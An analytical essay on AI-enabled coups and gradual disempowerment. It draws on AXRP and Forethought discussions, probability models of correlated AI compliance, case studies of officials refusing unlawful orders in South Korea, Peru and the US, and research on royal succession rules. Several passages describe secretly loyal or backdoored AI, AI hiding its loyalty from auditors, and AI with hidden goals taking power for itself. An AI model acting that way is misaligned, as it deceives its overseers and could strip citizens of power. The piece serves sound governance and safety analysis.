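Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked why arms manufacturers have not staged coups, since they make the weapons. Davidson knew of no case in which one had. He explained that the army trains the soldiers needed to use the weapons, and that several manufacturers would have to collude. An AI company, however, might supply both the weapon and its operator, and only one, two or three companies may have the most powerful systems.

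*Exclusive access* means a few people have far more capable AI than anyone else. Company executives would have it by default, while government officials would have to demand it, perhaps on grounds of national security. Forethought accepts that if everyone had the same capabilities, groups could keep one another in check. But it expects access to narrow because the cost of building the best systems is rising, a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull far ahead, and governments might merge the leading projects into one. Davidson doubts that exclusive access alone would be enough for a coup. He thinks its most obvious use would be getting advice on how to install loyal systems.

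Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was 10%, but called the number "very made up". He thinks it fairly likely that a few companies will control the most powerful AI and that their leaders will use it to gain influence. He is less sure that any of them would do something egregious, or that it would work. He suggested two uncertain steps at 40% each, which multiply to 16%, and treated this as roughly 10%. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, because a company and a president could each attempt a coup. He gave no time frame. The estimate rests on his intuitions, and someone who gave each step 20% would get 4%. He thinks the risk is greater in countries such as China and Russia, where rulers already face fewer checks.

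### Twenty officers

Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, all of whom must comply, and each would comply with probability 0.8. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012.

The plot succeeds about 1% of the time, even though any one of the officers would probably have gone along with it.

Suppose the officers were instead 20 copies of one AI model that complies with 80% of such plots. If every copy responds the same way, the plot succeeds 80% of the time. On average, 16 of the 20 comply in both cases. The only difference is that the copies either all comply or all refuse.

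Next, suppose that developers improve the model until it refuses 99% of the time. The table gives the chance that all 20 comply.

| | Deciding independently | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| **Each complies 80% of the time** | 1.2% | 80% |
| **Each complies 1% of the time** | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1% |

The improved model is far more law-abiding than the human officers, each of whom would refuse only one time in five. But replacing those officers with the model would leave the country about as safe from the plot as before.

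Real officers and real models both fall between these extremes. On Singh's account of coups, officers try to guess which side the others will join, so the 1% figure understates a human plot's chance of success. If the 20 officers moved as a block in only one plot out of ten, and otherwise decided independently, the plot would succeed 9% of the time. Copies of a model can also respond differently from one another, because a model's output is usually partly random. If the improved model's 1% of failures came from randomness that affected each copy separately, the 20 copies would almost never all comply. The danger comes from failures with a shared cause, such as a flaw in training or an order worded so that every copy treats it as legal.

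The calculation also assumes that the plot needs all 20 officers. Davidson suggests that 10% of the forces might be enough if the rest stood aside, which would mean 2 officers out of 20. If each officer independently refuses 99% of the time, the chance that at least two comply is 1.7%, compared with 1% for copies of one model. Filan argued on AXRP that AIs as diverse as people would be harder to use in a coup. That is true of plots that need many participants, but diversity gives little protection against plots that need only a few.

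A model with a 99% refusal rate can also be secretly loyal to someone, just as one with a good test record can have a backdoor. The important figure is then how often it refuses that person.

The argument that AI would make rules more reliable also depends on copies of an AI behaving alike, because a general then can't win them over one by one. The two sides disagree about whose wishes the copies will follow.

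### Elections that decide less

AI might also free rulers from the public without a coup. In December 2025 the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi asked Hadshar why people who had fought for the vote would let anyone take it away. Hadshar replied that she did not expect the United States to abolish elections. In her scenario, small groups inside the parties still choose the candidates, but they increasingly leave the work to biased AI run by large technology companies, and the resulting candidates approve of what those companies are doing. Most people have no job and vote for whoever promises the best state payments. Meanwhile a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and where investment goes, and shape what the public believes.

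In selectorate theory's terms, the winning coalition in this scenario is still half the voters. But they choose among candidates whom the companies have already accepted, and they can no longer threaten to withdraw their labour. Hadshar thinks deliberate power grabs, the loss of economic leverage and the public's growing difficulty in understanding events would reinforce one another. People would find it harder to resist a power grab without leverage, and they might not try if they could not tell what was happening.

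*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without anyone wanting it. States serve people partly because people vote, the paper argues, but perhaps even more because states need them as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Competition will push governments to replace these people with AI, because countries that keep humans in those roles may fall behind. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies then has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Politicians would still pass laws, but they would increasingly rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Hadshar expects a small group of humans to end up in control, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think humans could lose control altogether.

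Kulveit and colleagues' main comparison is with *rentier states*, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. They say that such states can use their wealth to keep elites and the army loyal. But Norway was a democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and still is, so this kind of income need not undermine well-established elections. Norway is only a partial test, however, because its government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army.

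Niu describes how power can move inside a government while every office stays in place. He separates *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the practical capacity to govern. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister so that he could hold all executive power himself. No emperor could handle all the documents that arrived, so secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each one. The emperor could approve it or write his own, but writing his own meant working through the case from the beginning, so approval became the habit and the secretaries did much of the governing. Niu expects the same to happen when officials sign decisions drafted by AI. He draws another parallel with the Tang dynasty, when the eunuchs who carried documents to the emperor gained power by choosing which ones he saw first. AI that searches a ministry's files and ranks the results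 has a similar influence over what a minister reads.

His modern evidence is much weaker than his history. He studied ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024 and found that when a country put more of its government services online, any AI failures were less likely to appear in the public record. He suggests that digital administrations may absorb their failures before the public hears of them. The main estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the version that is significant uses six countries and 48 observations. Niu presents the study as a plausibility check and accepts that the governments with fewer recorded failures may simply have been safer. Even a firm result would be little evidence of who makes decisions inside a ministry, because his data cover publicity about AI failures and the quality of online services.

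Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the broader criticism that gradual scenarios show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He says that in *Gradual Disempowerment*, feedback between the economy, culture and the state only ever makes things worse. People also respond to what they expect, as when customers who believe that a bank will fail rush to withdraw their money and cause it to fail. So fear of AI could start major political conflicts well before AI can do what people fear.

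Hadshar gave Qureshi several reasons why opposition might fail even if almost everyone stood to lose. Events could move faster than institutions can respond, and people might mistake a permanent shift of power for ordinary corruption. War or unemployment could distract them. Many members of the current elite might also become so rich that they stopped objecting. These are good reasons to doubt that resistance would succeed, but they don't prove it would fail. A strike or a mass resignation hurts a government only while it still needs the people who walk out, so much depends on timing. If Jedlička is right that conflict would begin early, the public would have the most leverage at that point.

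### Rival suppliers, owners and disloyal AI

Competition between AI companies should make some coups harder. Suppose two companies each supply the model for 10 of the 20 officers, and each model refuses 99% of plots independently of the other. A plot then succeeds once in 10,000 attempts instead of once in 100. Davidson suggested on AXRP that the two companies' models could check each other for secret loyalties, and that one company's AI could operate a robot while the other's could shut it down.

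These arrangements would work best against a company executive, who controls only one of the models. They would do less to stop a president, because he can demand obedience from both suppliers, and if both comply, he again has a single loyal army. The two models might also fail in the same ways if their developers train them on similar data. Forethought seems right to conclude that several competing AI projects would reduce the risk of a coup, but that a serious risk would remain.

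Another objection applies mainly to the gradual route. If AI reliably does what its owner wants, shareholders, directors and ministers can each tell their AI to protect their position. They can do this out of self-interest and without agreeing with one another, so it is hard to see how humans as a whole would lose power. Defenders of the gradual route can answer that a company that tells its AI to win at any cost may beat one that tells its AI to win while keeping humans in charge. But the second company might lose very little, because its AI could compete just as hard and leave the humans to decide what to do with the proceeds.

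That makes it more likely that some human would be in control, at least if developers can build AI that reliably serves its owner. But it does not help people who own very little and whose main formal claim on power is a vote. A vote counts only if the police and army will act on the result. Shares are not much safer, because an owner whose property the president seizes also needs somebody to enforce a court order. The survival of either claim would depend on whom the armed forces obeyed.

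Usurpers might also hesitate because they could not trust the AI. On AXRP, Filan suggested to Davidson that if a company can build an AI that hides its true loyalty from outside auditors, its chief executive should wonder whether the AI is hiding something from him too. Even if he were 95% sure of its loyalty, he would be taking a one-in-20 chance of handing the country to the AI, and he probably has a comfortable life already. Davidson replied that the company might have better tests than the auditors, and that it might accept a similar risk just to release the product. He agreed that a plotter would want to spread the AI more widely and quickly than he otherwise would, and that worries about its loyalty could hold him back.

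Such worries could stop a careful plotter, but not necessarily a reckless one. Forethought notes that a coup using AI with hidden goals might succeed for a time, until the AI took power for itself. The elected government would have lost power whether the plotter or the AI ended up in control.

Even if the AI were perfectly obedient, the ruler would depend on it for nearly everything he knew. The Ming emperors removed their chief minister and came to rely on secretaries, but they could still ask a general or a provincial governor for a second opinion. A ruler who had replaced all his officials with AI would have few people left to tell him that its reports were wrong. So he would not be as free as the fourth premise claims, but this limit would not protect his people the way an officer's refusal to fire on a crowd does, because a misinformed ruler might have a crowd fired on by mistake.

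## Refusal by officials and soldiers as a check on rulers

How much a constitution would lose if AI replaced soldiers and officials depends on how well their refusals have protected it so far. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, rates that protection highly. He thinks most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even under a direct order, which limits what a commander can do. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites several South Korean commanders whose refusal to follow orders in 2024 "probably prevented a greater catastrophe". The trials that followed have produced an unusually full record of who gave which order and who ignored it.

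### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at 22:27 on 3 December 2024, during a long dispute with the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly. South Korea's constitution allows this in a war or comparable emergency, but the president must lift martial law if a majority of all 300 lawmakers demand it. In 1952, however, the president ignored a similar demand, according to *Testing Democratic Resilience*, a post on the constitutional law blog ICONnect.

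Yoon tried to stop the vote. The Constitutional Court found that he sent troops and police to the Assembly and told the army's special forces to break down the doors and drag people out before there was a quorum (ruling in English in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025). Some lawmakers climbed the walls to get in. At 01:02, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law, and the cabinet lifted it before dawn.

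Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, describes several people who did not do as they were told that night.

| Who | Order or request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| **Colonel Kim Moon-sang**, who controlled access to Seoul's airspace | Let the martial law helicopters through | Refused three times, because nobody would say clearly what the flight was for |
| **Colonel Yoon Bi-na** and six other military lawyers | Support a search of the election commission's servers | Objected that the search would break the constitution and the Martial Law Act |
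| **Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young**, legal director of an army corps | Help set up a joint police and army control room | Reported that the order was illegal, and the corps sent no troops |
| **Hong Jang-won**, deputy head of the intelligence service | Help arrest people on the president's list | Did nothing, because the order made no sense to him |
| **Cho Ji-ho**, the national police chief | Arrest lawmakers and locate politicians, journalists and judges | Sent police to the Assembly but ignored the rest |
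| **Colonel Cho Sung-hyun** of the Capital Defense Command | Bring the lawmakers out | Told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge |

According to Won, the airspace refusals delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes. They arrived at 23:40, 82 minutes before the vote. Without the delay, the troops would have had just over two hours, and fewer lawmakers would have been inside when they landed.

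The Constitutional Court held that the Assembly could vote so quickly only because of "public resistance and the passive execution of duties by the military and police". In September 2026 a criminal court sentenced five senior commanders to between nine and 18 years. The judges also credited passive field officers, ordinary soldiers and resisting citizens with the lack of violence, according to *Martial Law Commanders All Sentenced to Prison* (Choi, 2026).

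Both courts stress passivity, and open refusal was rare. According to ICONnect, about 1,900 police officers blocked the Assembly and more than 200 soldiers entered it. Some people both obeyed and held back. General Park An-su, the martial law commander, issued the decree banning political activity but forbade the special forces to use tasers or blank rounds.

Even the best-known refusal is now disputed. Won praises Colonel Cho for holding his troops at the bridge, and the first special prosecutor declined to charge him for much the same reason. In August 2026 a second special prosecution team charged him with playing an important part in the insurrection. The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* sets out the dispute. Prosecutors say he ordered troops to carry blank ammunition and to move towards the Assembly with batons. His lawyers reply that he took the operation for an unannounced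 counter-terrorism drill and deliberately kept his men at the bridge to avoid a clash. It is hard to tell from a distance whether a unit is stalling or waiting for its next order.

Rulers can also choose officers who are less likely to refuse. Financial News (2026) reports a prosecutor's allegation that Yeo In-hyung, who headed military counterintelligence, kept generals who opposed martial law from being promoted in the months before the declaration. If that is right, Yoon's plan failed even after his side had screened the top of the army, though it could not screen every colonel who might question orders.

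### Peru, December 2022

On 7 December 2022, Peru's Congress was due to vote on whether to remove President Pedro Castillo. Shortly before noon he announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and would rule by decree and reorganise the courts. The constitution lets a president dissolve Congress only after Congress has rejected two cabinets, which it had not done.

The head of the national police, Raúl Alfaro, later testified that Castillo phoned and told him to close Congress and arrest the attorney general, but Alfaro did neither. Ministers resigned, and the armed forces and police issued a joint statement that they would not support acts against the constitutional order. Congress met anyway and removed Castillo with 101 of its 130 votes. He set off for the Mexican embassy, but his own police escort detained him on the way. In November 2025 a Supreme Court panel sentenced him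 to more than 11 years in prison for conspiring to commit rebellion.

The army backed Fujimori's self-coup in 1992. Castillo's generals may have refused to back his out of loyalty to the constitution, but they gave up little by refusing. He was on his fifth cabinet in less than 17 months, had few allies in Lima and had apparently arranged no military support, so an officer who cared only about his career would also have refused.

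The security forces upheld the rule about who was president but were then willing to shoot citizens for the new president, which counts against Fisher's claim about soldiers and civilians. Castillo's vice-president, Dina Boluarte, succeeded him, and his supporters protested in the streets. Human Rights Watch, in *Deadly Decline* (2023), counted 49 protesters and bystanders killed in the unrest. Ten people died after soldiers opened fire in the city of Ayacucho, eight days after the army had refused to help Castillo.

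### The United States, November 2020 to January 2021

Most of the people President Donald Trump asked to help overturn the 2020 election were civilians, and many were Republicans who had wanted him to win. The House committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol described their responses in its December 2022 final report.

On 2 January 2021 Trump called Brad Raffensperger, who ran Georgia's elections, and asked him to find 11,780 votes, one more than Joe Biden's margin. Georgia had already counted the votes three times, and Raffensperger refused. In Arizona, the speaker of the state house, Rusty Bowers, rejected a plan to replace the state's electors. Vice President Mike Pence declined to throw out electoral votes when he presided over the count in Congress, saying the Constitution gave him no such power.

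The Justice Department came closer to giving way. Its acting head, Jeffrey Rosen, would not say that fraud had tainted the election, so Trump considered replacing him with Jeffrey Clark, an official who had drafted a letter casting doubt on Georgia's result. On 3 January the department's senior officials warned Trump that they would resign together if he did, and he dropped the idea. One resignation would have been easy to absorb, but a mass resignation would have caused a public scandal and left Clark with a department he could not run.

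The army never faced the same test. Trump's outside advisers drafted an order for the Defense Department to seize voting machines, but he did not issue it. The Army's civilian head and its top general had said publicly in December that the military had no role in deciding an election. Their statement is good evidence of how they would have responded to such an order, but not of how every unit would have acted.

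Reluctance to put soldiers near an election would have hindered a self-coup on 6 January, but it also hindered the defence of the vote count. The National Guard reached the Capitol about four hours after the Capitol Police first asked for it. The committee found no deliberate delay and blamed confusion and institutional caution.

Many people cooperated, including 84 who signed certificates naming themselves as Trump's electors in seven states that Biden had won. Some of those who refused suffered political setbacks. The Michigan Republican Party declined to renominate Aaron Van Langevelde, who had cast a decisive vote to certify the state's result, and Bowers lost his next primary. In November 2025, after returning to office, Trump pardoned Clark and dozens of others. American officials who face such a request in future will have drawn different lessons from those drawn by South Korean officials.

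### Disobedience in order to take power

Human discretion has also destroyed constitutions, since a coup begins when soldiers disobey their government. *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), the standard count by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, lists 457 attempts, or more than seven a year, of which 227 succeeded. It includes any illegal and overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the chief executive, and counts an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne's later updates bring the total to about 490 by 2023, so the pace has dropped to between two and three a year since 2010.

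Many of the rulers whom soldiers overthrew had seized power themselves, so these figures do not measure how many constitutions soldiers have broken. The Portuguese officers who rebelled in 1974 ended a dictatorship and opened the way to democracy. Still, anyone who counts refusals as a benefit of human armies has to weigh them against hundreds of coups.

Refusing orders and seizing power can even be the same event. In October 2025, soldiers from a unit in Madagascar called CAPSAT refused to shoot at protesters and joined them. Three days later, one of the unit's colonels announced that the army was taking power, and by the end of the week he was president.

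South Korean law requires soldiers to obey official orders, but the Defense Ministry is considering whether to let them challenge orders of doubtful legality and, in some cases, refuse them. The Korea Herald's *Defense Ministry considers ways to enable troops to challenge unlawful orders* reports that opposition lawmakers fear the provision could be abused and could damage the chain of command.

Powell and Thyne's count leaves out self-coups. The political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright, writing after Yoon's attempt, estimated that roughly four in five self-coups by elected leaders succeed, so Yoon's and Castillo's failures were exceptions. Refusal by soldiers and officials can explain at most the one in five that fail. Forces that never refused could therefore raise the success rate from about 80% to nearly 100%.

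That understates the loss, because leaders who expect an order to be refused mostly do not give it. Nobody can count the presidents who considered closing a legislature but decided that the army would refuse. With an obedient AI force, some presidents in that position would go ahead, and the number of attempts could rise by far more than the success rate.

### Soldiers facing a crowd

Refusal also matters when a ruler has already broken the rules and the public resists. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a government or end an occupation. Security forces defected on a large scale in about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns, and campaigns were much more likely to succeed when this happened.

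Part of that association must arise because a campaign's likely success leads soldiers to defect. If coups are coordination games, soldiers will abandon a government because they see it is losing, and their defection will then appear to have caused an outcome that was already likely. The other half of the successful campaigns won without defections, perhaps because strikes or the loss of allies made the ruler's position hopeless.

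Sharon Nepstad's *Mutiny and Nonviolence in the Arab Spring* (2013) suggests why some soldiers stay loyal by comparing the 2011 uprisings in Egypt, where the army abandoned President Hosni Mubarak, and Bahrain, where it stood by the king. Bahrain's forces were largely Sunni in a country with a Shia majority, and many came from abroad. They had few relatives among the protesters and much to lose if the protesters won. Rulers have long hired outsiders for this reason. An AI force under a ruler's control would be an extreme case of this practice, because it would have no relatives among the protesters at all.

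A single refusal seldom saves protesters if the ruler can find someone else who will obey. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the Chinese army's 38th Group Army into Beijing against the student demonstrators. His superiors replaced him, and a military court sent him to prison for five years. In June his old unit was among those that shot their way into the city.

### Law, conscience and self-interest

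People refuse orders for different reasons, and AI built to follow rules would preserve some of these reasons better than others.

*Refusal on grounds of law* is the easiest kind for AI to reproduce. Colonel Kim in effect applied a simple rule, that a flight with no stated purpose gets no clearance, and software could apply it without fear or fatigue. Raffensperger had to compare two vote totals. A well-designed AI might do better than people, because every control room would have the equivalent of Lieutenant Colonel Ryu, whereas in South Korea other army corps did send troops.

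Orders are harder to judge when their legality depends on disputed facts. The South Korean police chief's lawyers, quoted by The Asia Business Daily, argued that a non-lawyer could not have been sure within three hours that martial law was clearly unconstitutional. The Constitutional Court took 111 days to decide the case. An AI could read the Martial Law Act in seconds, but it would still need to know whether there was an emergency, and a president can manufacture one. Yoon sent drones into North Korea in 2024. An appeals court found that the flights were meant to provoke the North and create a pretext for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). His lawyers said he was responding to rubbish-filled balloons the North had floated over the border.

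An AI would not always have to decide whether an emergency was real before refusing an order. Whether or not South Korea faced an emergency, nobody had the right to stop lawmakers from voting on it. An AI given only that rule could have refused an order to drag them out. It would have had more trouble judging an order to secure the building against terrorists, which is roughly what Colonel Cho says he thought he was doing.

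*Refusal on grounds of conscience* rests on the belief that an order is wrong, whatever the law says. The police chief testified that he ignored the arrest order because he felt "this is not right" (Financial News, 2025). Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki, who was ordered to remove lawmakers and disperse citizens, said that a soldier owes obedience only when the mission is to defend the nation and its people. AI that only follows rules would not provide this protection, which matters most when a ruler has changed the law before giving the order. Nor would it break the law out of conscience, as the men who tried to kill Hitler did, and as many officers who overthrew elected governments say they did to save the nation.

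*Refusal out of self-interest* would disappear, unless designers gave an AI something like a career to protect. Yoon's bodyguards show how much self-interest can matter. They blocked investigators who came to arrest him on 3 January 2025. The authorities warned that anyone who resisted could face arrest, and came back on 15 January with about 3,000 police officers. Although the law was the same, the guards now had more to lose by resisting, and most of them stood aside.

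The later trials work in the same way. The Korea Times' *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role* (2026) reports the punishment of an officer whose troops broke the Assembly's windows and cut its power. Officers who read about him have a new reason to hesitate before following similar orders. But these sentences came after the attempt failed. If Yoon had won, prosecutors might have gone after Colonel Kim for obstructing the helicopters, so fear of prison protects the constitution only when officers expect the attempt to fail. The threat of prison would not deter a drone, so courts would have to deter the people who train and command it, and there would be far fewer of them.

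Few people refuse for only one reason. A frightened officer can cite the law because it is a respectable reason, and an officer with moral doubts may find the courage to act on them only when the coup seems to be failing. Much of the delay to Yoon's forces came from soldiers who stated no objection but moved slowly, asked for clarification and avoided using force. An AI would presumably carry out an order at once if it judged the order lawful, and refuse if it judged it unlawful. If AI removed these delays, more would depend on whether its first judgement was correct.

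### What the record cannot settle

The famous refusals are a biased sample. People who refused have good reason to say so afterwards, especially if they are on trial, while people who complied say as little as they can. When a self-coup succeeds, its leaders control the archives, and officers who stalled keep quiet. South Korea's record is so detailed because Yoon's attempt failed and the courts stayed open.

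No state is known to have automated enough of its army or civil service to test what happens when no soldiers or officials are left to refuse orders. Governments are starting to use AI, but people are still involved. Forethought cites reports that the US military used Claude for targeting in its conflict with Iran and in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but human troops carried out the raid. In September 2025, Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister, with a role in public procurement, and made the prime minister responsible for it.

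This check could start to disappear well before robots replace infantry. Colonel Kim had a desk job approving flights, which is much easier to automate than a special forces raid. A government could give such jobs to software simply to save money and time, with a rule that military flights get priority in an emergency. Software following that rule would have cleared Yoon's helicopters at 22:46.

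## Succession rules and the survival of rulers

Soldiers and officials can refuse an unlawful order only after someone has decided to give it. A good succession rule might prevent some of those decisions by leaving fewer people with a reason to seize power. The longest record of such rules comes from monarchies and dictatorships. Some of their rules gave people a motive to kill the ruler even when officials applied them faithfully, so an AI that carried out a constitution exactly might not protect it.

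### The crown-prince problem

A dictator who grows old without naming a successor worries the generals and ministers around him. They support him because he rewards them, and he can't reward them after his death. If they expect a fight over his office, each has reason to prepare for it, or to try to seize power first and hope the others accept it. Political scientists call this the *coordination problem*. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell 2014) adds Montesquieu's point that when the succession is open, a contender who holds back may be imprisoned or killed anyway, so he risks less by being ambitious.

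Naming a successor gives the elite someone to rally around, but it also creates what the political scientist John Herz in 1952 called the *crown-prince problem*. The position brings the successor allies and resources, and he will rule for longer if the ruler goes sooner. Sheikh Hamad of Qatar had been heir apparent for 18 years and was defence minister when he overthrew his father in 1995. Elizabeth I of England avoided the danger by refusing for 44 years to name an heir, which left her chief minister to prepare secretly for her death.

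The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that automatic hereditary succession eases both problems. Under *primogeniture*, the eldest son inherits. He is a focal point for the elite because everyone knows who he is. He is also usually a generation younger than the king, so he can wait to inherit.

A simple calculation shows why the heir's age matters. Suppose the heir expects to live another *L* years and the king another *T*. The heir can expect to rule for *L* − *T* years if he waits, or *pL* years if he attempts a coup that succeeds with probability *p* and kills him if it fails. Take a king of 50 who has 15 years left. His son of 25 expects another 40 years, so he gets 25 years on the throne by waiting and an average of 20 from a coup with an even chance of success. The king's brother, who is 48, expects another 17 years, so he gets 2 years by waiting and an average of 8.5 from the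 same coup. A coup gives the son more expected years on the throne than waiting only if its chance of success is above 62.5%, while the brother's threshold is about 12%.

The heir must also believe that he will still be the heir when the king dies. If *q* is the chance that he keeps his place, he does better by waiting only when

q(L − T) ≥ pL.

If *q* is 0.6, the son expects 15 years from waiting and 20 from a coup. Even a young heir is therefore dangerous to a king who can change his mind. An automatic rule makes the heir less dangerous because it keeps *q* high.

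In one model, however, a fixed order of succession can make conflict between a ruler and his heir more likely, since it stops the ruler from choosing someone less threatening. *Last step to the throne* (Zhou, 2021) models a ruler who wants a strong successor but fears him, and a successor who keeps a low profile while his power grows. They are most likely to clash in the middle of their relationship, because a ruler near death has less to gain from replacing his heir. Even if an heir is willing to wait, other people can use him to take power. When Queen Isabella and her allies overthrew Edward II of England in 1327, they put his 14-year-old son on the throne and governed in the boy's name.

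### European monarchs, 1000 to 1800

Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's claim on 961 monarchs in 42 European states. They sorted the states' succession laws into three types: primogeniture, election by the elite (usually from within one royal family), and *agnatic seniority*, under which the throne passes to the ruler's brothers before the next generation. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him, forced him to abdicate or killed him in a civil war.

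| | Primogeniture | Election | Brothers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monarchs** | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| **Share deposed** | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| **Average reign** | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| **Average age gap between monarch and successor** | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

Monarchs under primogeniture reigned longer partly because they came to the throne younger, at 26 on average, compared with 35 under brother inheritance. When Kokkonen and Sundell controlled for general trends over time, they found that a monarch's risk of deposition in any given year was 75% lower under primogeniture than under election. It was still 63% lower when they also controlled for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state.

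Kings who were already strong might have found it easier to impose primogeniture, so the study also compares each state only with itself, relying on the 12 that changed their rule. In that comparison, the yearly risk was 66% lower under primogeniture than under election. Lasting differences between states, such as those between France and Poland, therefore cannot explain the result, but a state might still have adopted primogeniture just as its kings were becoming more secure for other reasons.

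The study counts a succession law only if at least one succession followed it and the new monarch kept the throne for a year. That is reasonable in a study of rules that people used, but it leaves out laws that failed at the first attempt. The results are therefore better evidence of the effects of working rules than of the effects of writing a rule down. Poland, for example, adopted hereditary succession in its 1791 constitution, but its neighbours had divided up the whole country before anyone could inherit under it.

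Monarchs fared worst under brother inheritance, even though it usually identified the next ruler clearly. Kokkonen and Sundell conclude that a ruler was safer with no clear successor than with one of about his own age. The comparison within states supports this conclusion: the yearly risk to a ruler was about 2.6 times as high under brother inheritance as under election. In the comparison across states, the difference is no longer statistically significant once controls are added.

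Kokkonen and Sundell also found that monarchs succeeded by brothers were four to six times as likely to have been deposed as those succeeded by sons. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the coup partly determines who the successor is. A brother who kills the king and takes the crown appears in the data as the king's successor, whether or not he was next in line. The researchers acknowledge the problem, but could not identify every intended heir.

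Grown sons may also have protected kings by leading armies for them, as well as by being willing to wait for the throne. *Blood Is Thicker than Water* (Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2021), a study of 27 European monarchies, found that having more relatives made a monarch less likely to be overthrown. Male relatives mainly reduced the threat from outside the family, while female relatives also reduced the threat from within it.

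Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard studied coups against Danish monarchs between about 935 and 1849 and found them less common once the law made succession automatic and hereditary. He found much the same in Sweden, according to Kokkonen and Sundell, who caution that case studies may not generalise. A king could also keep his crown without governing. Christian VII of Denmark reigned from 1766 until he died in 1808, but he was severely mentally ill and other people governed for most of that time, including his son, who took control of the government in 1784 at the age of 16.

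### When a king dies in his bed

It is hard to measure the danger of successions by counting the wars that follow them, because a brewing war may have brought down the old ruler. Kokkonen and Sundell's later study, *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, gets around this by using rulers' natural deaths. Political unrest does not usually cause such deaths, so if civil wars cluster after them, the succession itself is probably to blame. Across 28 states and 800 years, they found that successions substantially increased the risk of civil war. The increase was smaller under primogeniture, and wars of succession declined drastically as hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones.

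In England in 1135, a king's choice of heir failed even though everyone knew it. Henry I's only legitimate son had drowned, so Henry had made his barons swear to accept his daughter Matilda. When he died, his nephew Stephen, who had sworn the oath himself, was crowned within three weeks. Many barons did not expect the others to fight for a woman's claim, and Stephen reached London before Matilda could. The civil war that followed lasted until 1153.

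Natural deaths isolate the effect of a succession better than the effect of the rule governing it. These deaths occurred more or less at random, but whatever led a kingdom to adopt primogeniture might also have made its nobles less inclined to fight.

### Competent heirs and spare sons

The drawback of this security was that rulers had to accept whoever was born first as heir. In its first two or three centuries, primogeniture seems to have made foreign enemies more likely to depose a monarch, perhaps because it put children and incompetents in charge of armies. Kokkonen and Sundell think that states with primogeniture later gained the advantage. Of the 19 states that used it throughout the period, 10 were still independent at the end, and only one of the others fell to conquest. None of the 11 states that kept election or inheritance by brothers survived to the end of the period.

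Geography might explain much of that contrast. Most of those 11 states lay in eastern and south-eastern Europe, including Serbia, Bosnia, Kiev and the Byzantine Empire, where Mongol or Ottoman armies reached them. Smith (2025), in *Storm from the Steppes*, studied more than 300 dynasties across Europe and Asia and found that rulers reigned for about 15 years on average where sons succeeded fathers, and about 6 years where they did not. But father-to-son succession survived mostly far from Inner Asia, where cavalry commanders could easily defect with their men to a more successful leader. A dynasty there needed a proven adult general and could not wait for a boy to grow up. Dynasties whose succession rule kept rulers safe could therefore lose to those whose rule got many rulers killed but produced better commanders.

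China complicates the case for an automatic rule. *Sons and Lovers* (Wang, 2018) compared more than 1,000 Chinese and European monarchs between 1000 and 1800. Chinese emperors held power about as long as European kings, according to Wang's summary, *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit*. Because emperors had concubines, they averaged nearly seven sons, and more than 80% had at least one son. European kings could have only one wife at a time and often died without a son. Yet fewer than half of the emperors who passed the throne down within the family gave it to their first-born, and the rest chose a younger son.

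So a ruler could gain much of the benefit by having plenty of heirs from the next generation, without naming a successor in advance. But letting the father choose was also dangerous. The Kangxi emperor named one son crown prince, removed him in 1708, restored him and removed him again in 1712, while the other sons built rival factions. The next emperor, Yongzheng, wrote his choice on a piece of paper and sealed it in a box, which was kept behind a tablet in the palace until he died. This gave the court one heir to unite behind when the emperor died, and until then no son could be sure that he had been chosen.

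Wang's comparison cannot show that having sons kept emperors safe. *A Longevity Mechanism of Chinese Absolutism* attributes the large rise in Chinese rulers' security between the seventh and tenth centuries mainly to less conflict within the elite. That rise came before most of the period Wang studied.

### Dictators with deputies

Modern dictators rarely pass power to their sons, and having a ruling party does little to predict a peaceful succession. Both findings come from *Autocratic Constitutions and Leadership Succession in Dictatorial Regimes*, an earlier version of the political scientist Anne Meng's research, which was presented at the New Economic School and covers successions from 1946 to 2015. *Winning the Game of Thrones* (Meng 2021) argues that constitutional rules do more to predict one. Such a rule has to protect the ruler from coups until he leaves and give his successor enough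 power to take over.

A named deputy might protect a ruler by reassuring the elite about the future and by making a coup harder, since anyone who topples the ruler must then deal with a deputy who expects to inherit power. Frantz and Stein (2017), in *Countering Coups*, found that dictators with succession rules faced fewer coup attempts. They suggest that the rules give some ambitious people more to gain by waiting than by plotting.

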